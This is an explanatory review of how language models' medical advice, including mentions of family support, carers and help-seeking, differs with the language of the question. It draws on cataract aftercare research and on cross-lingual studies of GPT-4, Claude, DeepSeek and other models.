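# Family and social context in medical advice from language models: differences between languages

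## Why do family and social circumstances matter in medical advice?

A large language model (from here on, a model) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. People ask models health questions in many languages. Besides medical facts, the answers sometimes mention relatives, carers, shared decisions, customs, religion, money or other circumstances of the patient's life. This family and social content can change with the prompt language, the language the user writes in. In a 2024 eye-care evaluation, for example, OpenAI's model GPT-4 stressed family support after surgery in Spanish but not in English. How much such a difference matters depends on what relatives do for patients and what patients want from them.

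### Going home after cataract surgery

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens, which surgeons treat by replacing the lens with an artificial one. They perform more than 28 million of these operations a year, according to *Dropless cataract surgery* (2026), and patients usually use eye drops for weeks afterwards. The London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas', in *After cataract surgery* (2022), prescribes drops for up to four weeks and tells patients not to drive, bend down, lift heavy objects or swim before their follow-up appointment, usually within six weeks. Severe pain or rapidly worsening sight is an emergency. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) adds sudden floaters, flashes of light or a dark "curtain" across the sight, which can mean a detached retina.

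A patient with a healthy spouse at home may find most of these rules easy to follow, but a widow who lives alone has to find someone to drive her to the check-up, carry the shopping and perhaps see whether her eye is redder than the day before. Haripriya, Baam and Ravindran (2016), surgeons at the Aravind Eye Hospital in India, warn in *Postoperative cataract care* that excellent surgery can end badly if the aftercare is inadequate.

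Eye drops are hard to use correctly after cataract surgery. *Dropless after cataract surgery (DACS)* (Birtel, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to do without the drops, cites one study in which up to 93% of first-time users put them in wrongly. It also cites electronic monitoring in which patients took, on average, about half of their doses after cataract or glaucoma surgery. *Empowering patients to manage their eye medication at home* (2023) advises that a relative or friend should put in the drops after an operation. People who do it alone can easily touch their eyelashes with the tip of the bottle, which risks infection, and a helper can see whether exactly one drop went in. If no one can help, the NHS may send a district nurse. Birtel and colleagues put the cost at £2,475 per patient for four visits a day over 28 days.

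The most obvious role for relatives is practical help, such as putting in drops. They may also help make decisions, such as whether to have the operation, and receive information about the patient, from the date of an appointment to a diagnosis. Advice to "involve your family" could refer to any of these roles, and a relative can easily have one without the others. A daughter can drive her father to the hospital every week and have no say in his treatment. A brother abroad can hear every test result but give no practical help. A patient can also want help with the cooking without wanting anyone to know why.

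In interviews, patients describe mixed experiences of family involvement in their care. *Patient Perspectives to Inform a Health Literacy Educational Program* (Jager, de Zeeuw and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 103 articles, mostly from the United States, Britain and Australia, on chronically ill people who have difficulty with health information. Relatives helped with medicines and diet, came to appointments to ask questions, and sometimes interpreted. Some spouses didn't help or made things worse, and the patients also wanted control over their own care. Swedish surgical patients in *Patient perceptions of barriers and facilitators for self-care in surgical fast-track programmes* (2026) valued having someone else there to listen at discharge. Some heart patients in *Patient perspectives on health care models in cardiac surgery* (2024), however, wanted their families less involved.

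### Carers, language and recovery

Involving a carer may help keep patients from being readmitted to hospital. In *The Moderating Effect of Caregiver Engagement in Transitional Care Intervention Outcomes*, Levoy, Rivera and colleagues (2021) pooled 54 randomised trials, with 31,399 participants, of programmes that support patients as they move from hospital to home. Programmes that engaged a carer cut the risk of readmission by 17% relative to the control groups (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.92). Programmes without a carer component cut it by 3%, which chance could explain (0.97, 0.87 to 1.08). The difference between these two effects only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05). The trials also did not randomise whether a programme engaged a carer, so the two kinds of programme may have differed in other ways.

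In a Dutch programme, hospitals in Amsterdam and Groningen trained relatives to help patients with breathing exercises, walking and eating after major abdominal cancer operations, and asked them to be present at least eight hours a day for five days. *Surgical outcomes in surgical oncology patients* (ARTIS Consortium, 2024) found no fall in readmissions among 301 patients. The rate was 16.4% with the programme and 10.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .11). The need for professional home care fell by 16.2%, as one would expect if relatives were doing the nurses' work.

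In *Psychosocial Outcomes in Patients Who Participated in a Hospital-Based Family Involvement Program*, Kreca, Musters and colleagues (2026) let patients choose their own group, because too many with strong preferences had dropped out under random assignment. Those who chose the programme were more often married, slept somewhat better and were more satisfied, but their anxiety, depression and self-rated health did not differ from the others'. Reassuringly, when Kreca, Albers and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of unplanned hospital visits and admissions in the programme group, in *The effect of family-centered care on unplanned emergency room visits*, they traced none to poor care by a relative. These relatives had training, while carers in *Recovery Experiences of Older Adults and Their Caregivers* (2026) often felt unprepared, for instance when the patient's pain was out of control.

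Seeing friends and relatives more often is only weakly associated with taking medicines as directed. *Association of functional and structural social support with medication adherence* covered 17,113 American adults. Those who saw more than ten close friends or relatives a month were 6% more likely to take their medicines as directed than those who saw three or fewer.

The evidence on language barriers is larger and also mixed. *Association of Language Barriers With Perioperative and Surgical Outcomes* (Joo, Fernández and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 29 observational studies of 281,266 surgical patients in English-speaking countries. Patients with limited English often had poorer access to surgery and more delays, and more were discharged to a nursing facility instead of home. But only one of five studies found more complications, and most found no link with readmission. Two later studies had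 similar results. *Clinical and Patient-Reported Outcomes in Non-English-Speaking Patients Undergoing Primary Total Knee Arthroplasty* (2026) found similar complication and readmission rates across language groups among 287 knee replacement patients. *Influence of Language Barriers on Postoperative Recovery After Hepatobiliary and Pancreatic Surgery* (2026) found no differences among 848 patients, though only 57 had a language barrier, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

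Relatives often interpret for patients who do not share a language with their clinicians, but not always well. *Language Barriers in the Delivery of Musculoskeletal Care and Future Directions* (Garcia-Lopez, O'Marr and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers posing as patients called orthopaedic offices in California. The offices told 28 of the 35 Spanish-speaking callers to bring a friend or relative to interpret. Yet in an American survey of 308 patients, summarised in *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* (2020), people with limited English were less likely to understand their medicines if a relative or friend had interpreted at discharge.

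Most of the figures on cultural fit come from diabetes research. *Effectiveness of Interventions to Improve Glycemic Control* (2026) pooled nine randomised trials among Asian and Pacific Islander patients in the United States, eight of which had adapted the programme to the patients' culture. HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar over the past two to three months, fell by 0.39 percentage points. Six of the nine trials compared the programme with a waiting list, so they show that an adapted programme works better than waiting, but not whether it works better than the same programme without the adaptation. *Improving behavioural interventions in healthcare to address the needs of disadvantaged groups* (2026) cites a similar figure, 0.41 at six months, from 12 studies of 1,495 people. An older review of reviews, *Supported self-management for people with type 2 diabetes* (2018), found the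 long-term benefit inconsistent. None of these trials, on carers or on culture, tested the effect of a written answer that only mentions the family.

### Who decides

Western medical ethics gives the decision to the patient. Individual autonomy means that people act on wishes they endorse on reflection, and doctors apply this principle through informed consent, the conversation and signature before a treatment. In family-centred decision-making, relatives weigh the options with the patient and sometimes make the decision themselves. In *Clinicians' experiences of obtaining informed consent for research and treatment* (2024), twenty clinicians in Pakistani cities described families deciding for patients as ordinary practice. This troubled them because they had a duty to the individual patient, although they thought most families meant well. In Japan, according to *Can physicians' judgments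 of futility be accepted by patients?* (2012), patients themselves want their relatives involved and may follow the family's opinion over their own.

Western and Eastern patients may differ less than they seem to in how much they involve their families in medical decisions. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) argue that Western patients also decide by talking to relatives, friends and advisers, and that people in the West are "individualists in theory but not in practice". They build on relational accounts of autonomy, which hold that people develop the capacity to govern themselves through relationships with others. In their account, which they call scaffolded autonomy, other people and tools help patients understand a choice and apply their values to it, and this support is part of deciding autonomously. On this view, a woman who rings her sister before signing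 a consent form is exercising her autonomy. Allen and colleagues concede that relatives can also coerce patients, and that institutions in the West and East still differ in how they treat the family. Many Asian health systems formally recognise the family's role, and in some cultures doctors and relatives use euphemisms for a grave illness or withhold the diagnosis.

The argument for consulting the family is more convincing than the argument for letting the family decide. In *Desire for Information and Preference for Participation in Treatment Decisions*, about 66% of Indian cancer patients wanted to share the decision with their family, 13% wanted to leave it to the family and 21% wanted to decide alone. The same paper cites a large North American study in which families controlled the decision in only 1.5% of cases. The comparison is loose because the Indian figures measure what patients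 wanted, while the North American figure measures what happened.

The Indian figures also show how much people within one country differ, as does *Family dynamics in a multi-ethnic Asian society*, a survey of elderly kidney patients in Singapore. In that survey, 38% wanted to make the final decision alone, 36% wanted to make it with family, doctors or both, and 26% wanted to leave it to them. About half (49%) wanted the final decision made without their family, whether by themselves, a doctor or both. Only 27% said they usually decided alone, so practice did not always match preference. *Factors underlying surrogate medical decision-making in middle eastern and east Asian women* (2020), which studied decisions made for someone else, also found several models of decision-making in each group and "no one-size-fits-all solution".

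Deciding with the family is a norm, meaning that a community expects it but any one member may reject it. Assuming that a patient follows the norm because she seems to belong to the community is stereotyping. In the Singapore survey, this assumption would have been wrong about the wishes of half the patients.

### What a model has to go on

Like a doctor, a language model can ask who is at home, but if it answers straight away, it has only the text of the conversation to work from. It computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the question and what it has written so far, then picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats. The likelihoods come from training, first on a large amount of text and then usually on examples and ratings of good answers. Many models also use this procedure to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.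 A Spanish question and its English translation are different inputs, and the procedure does not guarantee the same advice for both.

Users sometimes supply a cultural cue, which is anything in the conversation other than the prompt language that hints at customs or values, such as a mention of fasting for Ramadan. Often they supply none. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that language is always present, while the health system, the local guidelines and the user's beliefs enter only if somebody states them. Without a cue, language becomes the default proxy for the user's culture, but it is a poor one. The paper's example is a question in Spanish, which may come from a physician in Madrid, a community health worker in rural Oaxaca in Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. These three largely share a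 language, but they differ in health beliefs, clinical norms and available resources. A user's language can also change while her family stays the same, as when a bilingual woman asks in English at work and in Spanish at home.

Answers can differ in content, meaning what they recommend (such as using the drops for four weeks), or in communication, meaning how they put it (such as how formal the tone is or how bluntly they name a risk). Cross-lingual consistency means that the same question gets the same content in every language, though the tone can vary. Cultural adaptation means changing the content or communication to fit the user's cultural setting, and researchers dispute how far a model should go. Cultural appropriateness is how well an answer fits the values and circumstances of the person asking while staying medically sound. Evaluators can score it against a rubric, which is a written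 list of criteria, and can leave the scoring to a model judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers.

Mentions of family in medical advice can be part of the content or part of how it is communicated. Advice to have somebody else put in the drops after eye surgery is content, and the reason for it, that the bottle tip can touch the lashes, applies in every language. A warm closing sentence about loved ones is communication. "Talk the operation over with your family before you decide" is content, although it may read like a similar courtesy, because it recommends a way of deciding that a patient may not want if she would rather keep her relatives out of it.

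## What did the eye-care study find in Spanish and English?

Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Multi-OphthaLingua* that GPT-4 stressed family support in Spanish, but their test was built on exam questions and involved no patients. They wanted to find out whether models know enough eye medicine to be useful and safe, and how much worse the models do in languages common in poorer countries. They first posted the paper in December 2024 and published it in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. Most of the paper concerns accuracy, and the finding about families takes up two sentences.

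### How the test worked

Seven ophthalmologists (eye doctors) wrote the questions in Portuguese, modelling them on Brazil's specialist exams. They aimed for questions whose correct answer would be the same everywhere. Each question has four options, and the subjects include anatomy, optics, cataract, squint and contact lenses. The team translated the questions by hand into English, Spanish, French, Filipino, Hindi and Mandarin. Ophthalmologists who spoke each language natively then checked the questions and answers for medical content, language and cultural appropriateness.

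Restrepo and colleagues report that the set has 1,184 questions, which seems to count each translation separately. GPT-4's scores fit a set of exactly 164 questions per language, with 44 on basic science and 120 on clinical practice and surgery. Across seven languages that makes 1,148, so the published total may have two digits swapped.

The researchers gave the test to six models. They prompted each one to write out a chain of thought and then choose a letter from A to D. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, to 0 so that repeated runs would give nearly the same answer. They averaged the scores over eight runs and kept the chains of thought for the doctors to read.

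### How accurate was GPT-4?

Share of correct answers (%), by model and prompt language:

| Model | English | Spanish | Portuguese | French | Filipino | Mandarin | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 58.5 | 56.7 | 55.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 57.3 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 44.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 42.1 |
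| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 37.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 33.5 | 32.9 | 29.9 | 33.5 | 26.2 | 29.9 | 29.3 |

GPT-4 answered 104 of the 164 questions correctly in English (63.4%), 107 in Spanish (65.2%), 85 in Filipino (51.8%) and 83 in Hindi (50.6%). Random guessing would average 41 correct answers.

The other five models did worse in Spanish, but GPT-4 answered three more questions correctly in Spanish than in English, a difference small enough to be chance. Another table in the paper shows the reverse, with GPT-4 scoring 66.4% unaided in English and 63.2% in Spanish, and Restrepo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. On the clinical and surgical questions, the group most likely to include care after an operation, GPT-4's main results work out to 75 correct answers in English and 76 in Spanish.

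GPT-4's accuracy was similar in the two languages, so weaker comprehension of Spanish probably doesn't explain why its Spanish answers mentioned the family. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

The eye-care study's scores are now out of date. In *Performance of foundation models vs physicians in textual and multimodal ophthalmological questions*, Rocha, Chong and colleagues found models comparable with expert ophthalmologists on text questions. The gap between languages has also narrowed for some tasks. *Consistent Performance of GPT-4o in Rare Disease Diagnosis Across Nine Languages* found that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, diagnosed 4,967 cases almost equally well in every language, though all nine are common on the web and the result may not hold for rarer ones. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) compared English with Brazilian Portuguese on clinical tasks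 and found the smallest gap for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, two models built to reason at length before they answer.

### What did the doctors see in the reasoning?

Ophthalmologists read the chains of thought to understand where the models went wrong. They noticed that GPT-4 emphasised family support when a question about post-operative care was in Spanish, but left it out in English and wrote more about clinical follow-up. Restrepo and colleagues thought the emphasis on family reflected norms in many Spanish-speaking countries, and they took the difference between the languages as a sign that models handle culture inconsistently.

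The doctors also found problems with particular words. The Filipino word *namamaga* can mean "swollen" or "inflamed", and GPT-3.5 always took it as "swollen". That could matter when diagnosing uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. The Portuguese word *mancha* can mean a spot or a stain, which made descriptions of an abnormal retina ambiguous. In Filipino, all the models tended to describe symptoms in everyday speech, such as *parang may lumutang na langaw* ("like there's a floating fly"), where an English answer would use "floaters".

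Restrepo and colleagues consider the fly imprecise. That is fair for a note between doctors, but a patient may well find the phrase clearer, and the old Latin name for floaters, *muscae volitantes*, means "flying flies". A participant in *Experiences of older adult Filipino-Americans surrounding eye surgery* valued the intimacy and frankness of talking to a doctor in Tagalog, the language on which Filipino is based. Whether an answer should mention family support also depends on who will read it.

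### How strong is the evidence on family support?

The paper quotes the model's words in the Filipino example, so a Filipino speaker can check it. For the family finding, the main text gives no transcript, no count and no measure of whether two doctors reading the same reasoning would have agreed. It also does not say how many questions were about post-operative care, which is not in its list of subtopics. Readers therefore cannot tell from the main text how often GPT-4 stressed the family in its Spanish answers. Restrepo and colleagues refer to an appendix for the complete analysis, but neither the PDF nor the web version of the paper includes it.

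The main text also reports the family finding for only two of the seven languages. Hindi would be a useful test of whether GPT-4 was following the norms of the places where people speak a language, since most of the Indian cancer patients in the survey described earlier wanted to share decisions with their families. The cultural explanation would gain support if GPT-4 showed the same emphasis in Hindi and Filipino. An emphasis in Spanish alone would suggest something peculiar to the Spanish questions or to the Spanish text in GPT-4's training. The paper also doesn't report whether any of the other five models showed this emphasis.

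Setting the temperature to 0 makes it less likely that GPT-4 mentioned the family on one run and not on another by chance, but translation could still have affected the answers. Translators often have to choose between words with slightly different connotations, and if the set had only a few post-operative questions, one such choice could have produced the whole difference.

A more serious problem is that the doctors read the chain of thought GPT-4 wrote while choosing between four answers to an exam question, rather than advice to a patient. If a patient had asked for instructions after cataract surgery, GPT-4 might have mentioned the family in both languages or in neither. The observation is some evidence that GPT-4's reasoning could differ between Spanish and English on the same question, but it is weak evidence about how often patients would have received different advice.

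### Did English omit something, or did Spanish assume something?

If the difference is real, GPT-4 may have left out something useful in English. Eye specialists who write in English treat the family as part of cataract care. *Pre- and postoperative communication with cataract patients and their family* advises eye teams to counsel patients and their families about what happens before, during and after the operation, and to make sure both have realistic expectations of the patient's sight afterwards.

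If GPT-4 wrote more about clinical follow-up in English than in Spanish, the Spanish answers may have had a gap too, since Spanish speakers need to know when to go back to the clinic as much as anyone does.

The difference may also mean that GPT-4 assumed something about Spanish speakers. The Spanish and English versions of a question described the same case, so GPT-4 could base such an assumption only on the language, which is a poor proxy for culture. Bui and colleagues describe workshops with citizens and health professionals across Latin America. The workshops' organisers want designers of health chatbots to treat the family as a decision-making unit, which lends some support to GPT-4's emphasis, at least for Latin American users. But the organisers also argue that culture is closely tied to economics, infrastructure, geography and local logistics, none of which GPT-4 could infer from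 the language of a question.

Which explanation fits better depends on what GPT-4 meant by family support. If it meant that somebody should help with the drops, the English answers left out sensible advice, but if it meant that relatives should have a say in the treatment, it was closer to stereotyping. The phrase "family support" sounds more like practical or emotional help, which suggests that the English answers left something out. Even if GPT-4 was right to raise the subject, it may have been wrong to assume that the patient had a family, because advice to rely on her children is of little use to a patient who has none.

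The finding is in tension with the aim of region-neutral questions. Restrepo and colleagues wanted the same correct answers everywhere, so they treat a gap in accuracy between languages as a fault. When they discuss the chains of thought, however, they want models to understand and navigate cultural contexts, which could require answers to differ. CLARA, the system they propose as a remedy, is meant to raise accuracy and narrow the gaps between languages, and they report no effect on family content. Bui and colleagues group the benchmark with work that favours cultural adaptation because native speakers prepared the questions, although a shared set of correct answers is typical of work that favours consistency.

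A model can meet both aims by choosing the same correct option everywhere and adapting only its explanation. But the paper does not report whether the emphasis on family ever changed which option GPT-4 chose. Region-neutral exam questions are also a poor test of whether mentioning family suits the person asking, because they don't come from a real person with a family.

### Have newer models been tested?

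Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the family comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The most similar studies measured other things. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* used 12 scenarios to compare Dutch and English versions of Dora, an automated system that questions patients after cataract surgery. Both versions detected redness, pain, floaters and flashing lights without error. They did not differ significantly (P = .32), though a test with 12 scenarios could detect only a large difference. The comparison covered symptoms and decisions about care, but not what the system might say about relatives.

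For *Performance evaluation of mainstream large language models in cataract science popularization Q&A*, two clinical experts wrote 20 common questions about cataracts, including some on post-operative care. The researchers scored the models' answers for readability, quality and educational suitability. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) used questions from participants, mostly older adults, who were practising wound care on a mock wound, but all the questions were in English.

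*Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026) comes closer to the missing measurement. It used a standard word-counting program to find terms about family, friends and social ties in models' answers to caregiving questions. The average share of these terms ranged from 4.4% of words for MedGemma to 4.9% for Llama. A similar count in Spanish and English would show how often a model mentions relatives, but not whether it recommends their help or just uses a friendly tone.

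The closest later test of language itself is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support. In another, a patient doubts a prescribed treatment, but the family thinks it is improper to question the doctor. Two model judges rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the group first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

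Jeripity Venkata compared answers to the same dilemma in English and in a language of the user's country, naming the country both times to isolate the effect of language. In the local language, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist (p = .017) and Gemini's was 0.14 points less collectivist (p = .034). GPT-5.4's advice was also slightly less collectivist, but chance could explain the difference (p = .097).

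These are small shifts on a five-point scale. After a standard correction for testing three models, Gemini's shift would not be significant and Claude's would be borderline. The two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and the study used Google Translate for the dilemmas, which may have changed their tone. It tested Spanish only for Mexico. If the directions of the shifts replicate, switching from English to the user's own language makes one model put the group first more often and another less often, so GPT-4's behavior in Spanish in 2024 is a poor guide to how later models or other companies' models behave.

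## Does the language of a question change other health advice?

When researchers asked models the same health questions in two or more languages, on subjects from depression to gallstones, the answers usually differed in some way. In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, English prompts led to firmer advice to see a therapist and higher severity ratings than Chinese prompts did. Answers in English and Chinese are now about equally accurate, but they still differ in how much practical detail they give, and which language gets more depends on the model.

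### Advice to seek help

Advice to see a therapist, like advice to rely on relatives, is about where a person should turn for support. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a short message from a friend who had trouble concentrating and no energy, which could suggest mild depression. The models rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist.

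Jia and colleagues prompted each model in English or Chinese and told it to answer like someone from China or someone from the United States. They ran each of the four combinations 100 times on each model in July 2025, which gave 800 pairs of ratings.

Average rating (0 to 100), by prompt language:

| Model and question | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o: how depressed is the friend? | 68.2 | 66.7 |
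| ChatGPT-4o: would you recommend a therapist? | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3: how depressed is the friend? | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3: would you recommend a therapist? | 70.0 | 46.1 |

Switching from English to Chinese lowered the therapist rating by 9 points for ChatGPT-4o and by 24 for DeepSeek-V3. ChatGPT-4o rated the friend's depression almost the same in both languages, so its depression rating probably doesn't explain the lower therapist rating in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 rated the depression at 40 in all 200 Chinese runs, and Jia and colleagues could not explain why.

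The prompt language affected the therapist ratings more than the country named in the prompt did. Naming China instead of the United States lowered DeepSeek-V3's rating by 13 points but did not significantly change ChatGPT-4o's. The two effects also reinforced each other for DeepSeek-V3, whose average rating works out to about 73 for an English prompt about the United States and 36 for a Chinese prompt about China.

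These differences are large, at least for DeepSeek-V3, but they come from a single prompt. Running it 100 times shows that a model responds to it consistently, and makes even small differences statistically significant. It does not show that the model would respond the same way to a prompt about a friend with panic attacks or a drinking problem. The models also gave numbers rather than written advice, so ChatGPT-4o's ratings of 72 and 81 could both lead to the same advice to see a therapist.

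The models were also told to imitate a person from a particular country, which makes the result harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues took the message from an experiment with human volunteers, in which Chinese–English bilinguals had more positive attitudes to mental health problems when they read about them in English. A model that gives lower ratings in Chinese may therefore be imitating bilingual people fairly well. The models might respond differently to a user who just wants advice.

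*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared written answers from Anthropic's model Claude to a prompt about emotional support in six languages. In every language Claude recommended listening, asking directly about self-harm and getting professional help. Only the German answers gave the number of a crisis line, the *Telefonseelsorge*. The Italian answers emphasised staying close (*stare vicino*) and thinking things through together (*ragionare insieme*).

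Of these results, the Italian emphasis on closeness most resembles GPT-4's emphasis on family support in Spanish, though friends can stay close too. Only one prompt covered the subject, so the emphasis may be specific to that prompt. The crisis line is a more practical difference, because someone in distress can call it immediately. But the number is for Germany, and a German speaker in Vienna or Zurich needs a different one, so Claude was using language as a proxy for where the user lives.

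### How serious a problem seems

GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were also more likely to underestimate the severity of depression in Chinese than in English. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) had both models classify the depression in social media posts, in English and in Chinese translation, as minimal, mild, moderate or severe.

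Overall accuracy was low and hardly differed between the languages. GPT-4o classified 44.6% of the posts correctly in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and Qwen3 44.7% and 41.7%. The types of error differed more, with both models underestimating the severity of depression more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated it only in Chinese for 43 posts and only in English for 11. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. The difference was largest for moderate and severe depression, where an underestimate matters most.

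However, GPT-4o overestimated 38 posts only in English and 19 only in Chinese, so part of the difference between the languages comes from English ratings that were too high.

Xu and Hu also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma, meaning negative attitudes to mental illness. One measures whether seeing a therapist would make the respondent feel inadequate or inferior. On its five-point scale, where a higher score means more stigma, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, and Qwen3 averaged 2.41 and 2.20. Most of the other questionnaires also showed more stigma in Chinese, although Qwen3 scored 3.30 in both languages on one of them.

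In another task, the models read conversations about a person with mental health difficulties and had to spot stigmatising remarks. GPT-4o found 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 found 54.7% in English and 44.1% in Chinese. False alarms were about equally rare in both languages.

The stigma scores are consistent with a cultural explanation, since surveys in China have found more shame about mental illness than surveys in Western countries, but the scores do not show that stigma caused the lower severity ratings. Xu and Hu ruled out some simpler explanations by showing that the main differences had the same direction when they used another translation and when they stopped telling the model to play a role. The study is still limited because its Chinese posts were translations. Chinese speakers may describe distress more through physical symptoms,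 so a model could do better or worse on posts originally written in Chinese.

Other tests have found higher ratings outside English. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), a model rated the urgency of crises, not all of them medical. Of the scenarios it labelled "Medium" in English, 51.5% became "High" after translation into other languages. Answers in English are therefore not always more alarming, and the Chinese results for depression may not hold for other languages or other problems.

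Answers about gallstones were again more alarming in English. *Guideline-based, but not error-free*, by Erdem, Canbak and colleagues, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on 14 patient questions in Turkish and English. Two surgeons compared the 84 answers with clinical guidelines. The English answers more often exaggerated a risk, while the Turkish answers more often explained too little.

### Accuracy

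The gap in accuracy between English and other languages used to be much larger. *Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. On one set of 1,134 questions, the model's answers contradicted the expert answer 3 times in English, 5 in Spanish, 14 in Chinese and 47 in Hindi. GPT-3.5 also graded the answers, although medical experts checked a sample. The model is now obsolete, so these results are mainly useful as a baseline for measuring progress.

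On simple health questions, models are now almost as accurate in Chinese as in English. In May 2025, Wu, Xu and colleagues asked 11 models 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections (*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). The models answered 95.3% correctly in English and 93.8% in Chinese, and language had no significant effect.

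The questions were so easy for these models that any difference between languages would be hard to detect. A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure the quality of the explanation that follows. When Wu and colleagues scored the explanations, they found one clear difference between the languages. DeepSeek R1 averaged 7.92 out of 10 for understandability in Chinese and 7.22 in English, so in this case English speakers got the less understandable explanations.

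Models are still less accurate in some other languages. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) asked seven models whether evidence supported 1,975 claims about food and health that British or European regulators had authorised. Among the 21 languages tested, accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian.

Regulators had authorised every claim, so "yes" was always the right answer and a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The lower score in Persian may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to agree rather than less knowledge. Several of the seven models were also small. In a second test of 9,088 true and false claims from an American collection, the models were wrong 28% to 44% of the time. Their accuracy varied at least as much with the topic and source of a claim as it had with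 language in the first test.

*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning* reports similar results for multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and several Claude and Gemini models did worse in some languages that have less text online, especially on questions that involved spatial anatomy or culturally specific terms. The models did not always do best in English.

The most recent test used open questions and newer models. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested answers about a disease in which bone in the hip joint dies and may collapse. Three orthopaedic specialists agreed on 36 patient questions in English and matching versions in Chinese. The researchers asked these questions of six flagship models, three from American companies and three from Chinese ones, and collected 432 answers by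 August 2026.

Two specialists checked each answer against a list of points that a good answer should include, without knowing which model had written it. The median accuracy score was 5 out of 5 for every model in both languages. Four English answers and four Chinese ones contained errors that the researchers classed as hallucinations, meaning claims that the guidelines contradicted or did not support. This is good evidence that the strongest models no longer give less accurate answers in Chinese, at least about this disease.

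### Facts and cultural setting

Answers in languages other than English may still rely on facts from English sources. Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A*, asked three open models health questions in Turkish, German, Chinese and Italian. They compared the answers with passages on the same facts from English Wikipedia and from Wikipedia in the language of the question. The answers agreed more closely with the English passages for all three models in all four languages. For example, Llama 3.3's answers to Turkish questions scored 30.9 for agreement with English Wikipedia and 27.4 for agreement with Turkish Wikipedia.

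The scoring tool worked only in English, so the researchers first translated the non-English passages, and translation errors may have lowered those passages' scores. Wikipedia is also not a medical standard, so an answer can differ from it and still be right.

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found what looks like the opposite. They wrote 20 requests for advice on health, business, education and other subjects, with no hint of the user's culture, and gave them to five small and medium-sized open models in six languages. They then translated all the answers into English and used a language model to assign each one to a culture, such as Indian, Chinese or Latin American. The assigned culture usually matched the original language.

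The two findings are compatible. An answer in Hindi could take its medical facts from English sources and still suggest Indian food or mention an Indian festival. But the judge had to pick one of six cultures for every answer, even if the answer had little cultural content, and phrasing that survived translation may have helped it guess. The result shows that answers carry traces of their original language, but not how much of the advice changed.

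Answers can differ only slightly in wording between languages. *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* compared answers that describe autism mainly in medical terms with answers that also present it as a natural difference between people. When the researchers asked ChatGPT from Turkey, 71% of its Turkish answers and 64% of its English answers were mainly medical. The share for English answers also varied by seven points between countries, from 57% in England to 64% in Turkey, so the gap between Turkish and English is weak evidence that language matters here.

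### Practical detail

Models often give the same main answer in different languages but add different information to it. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 426 questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. The study used GPT-4o to divide each answer into parts and compare each part with the English version.

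The short summary answering the question was inconsistent with the English one in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language. Advice to consult professionals or follow public health guidance was inconsistent in 43% to 83% of cases. Caveats about the individual patient were inconsistent most often, in 60% to 86% of cases. Turkish answers often left out caveats, professional advice or references to evidence.

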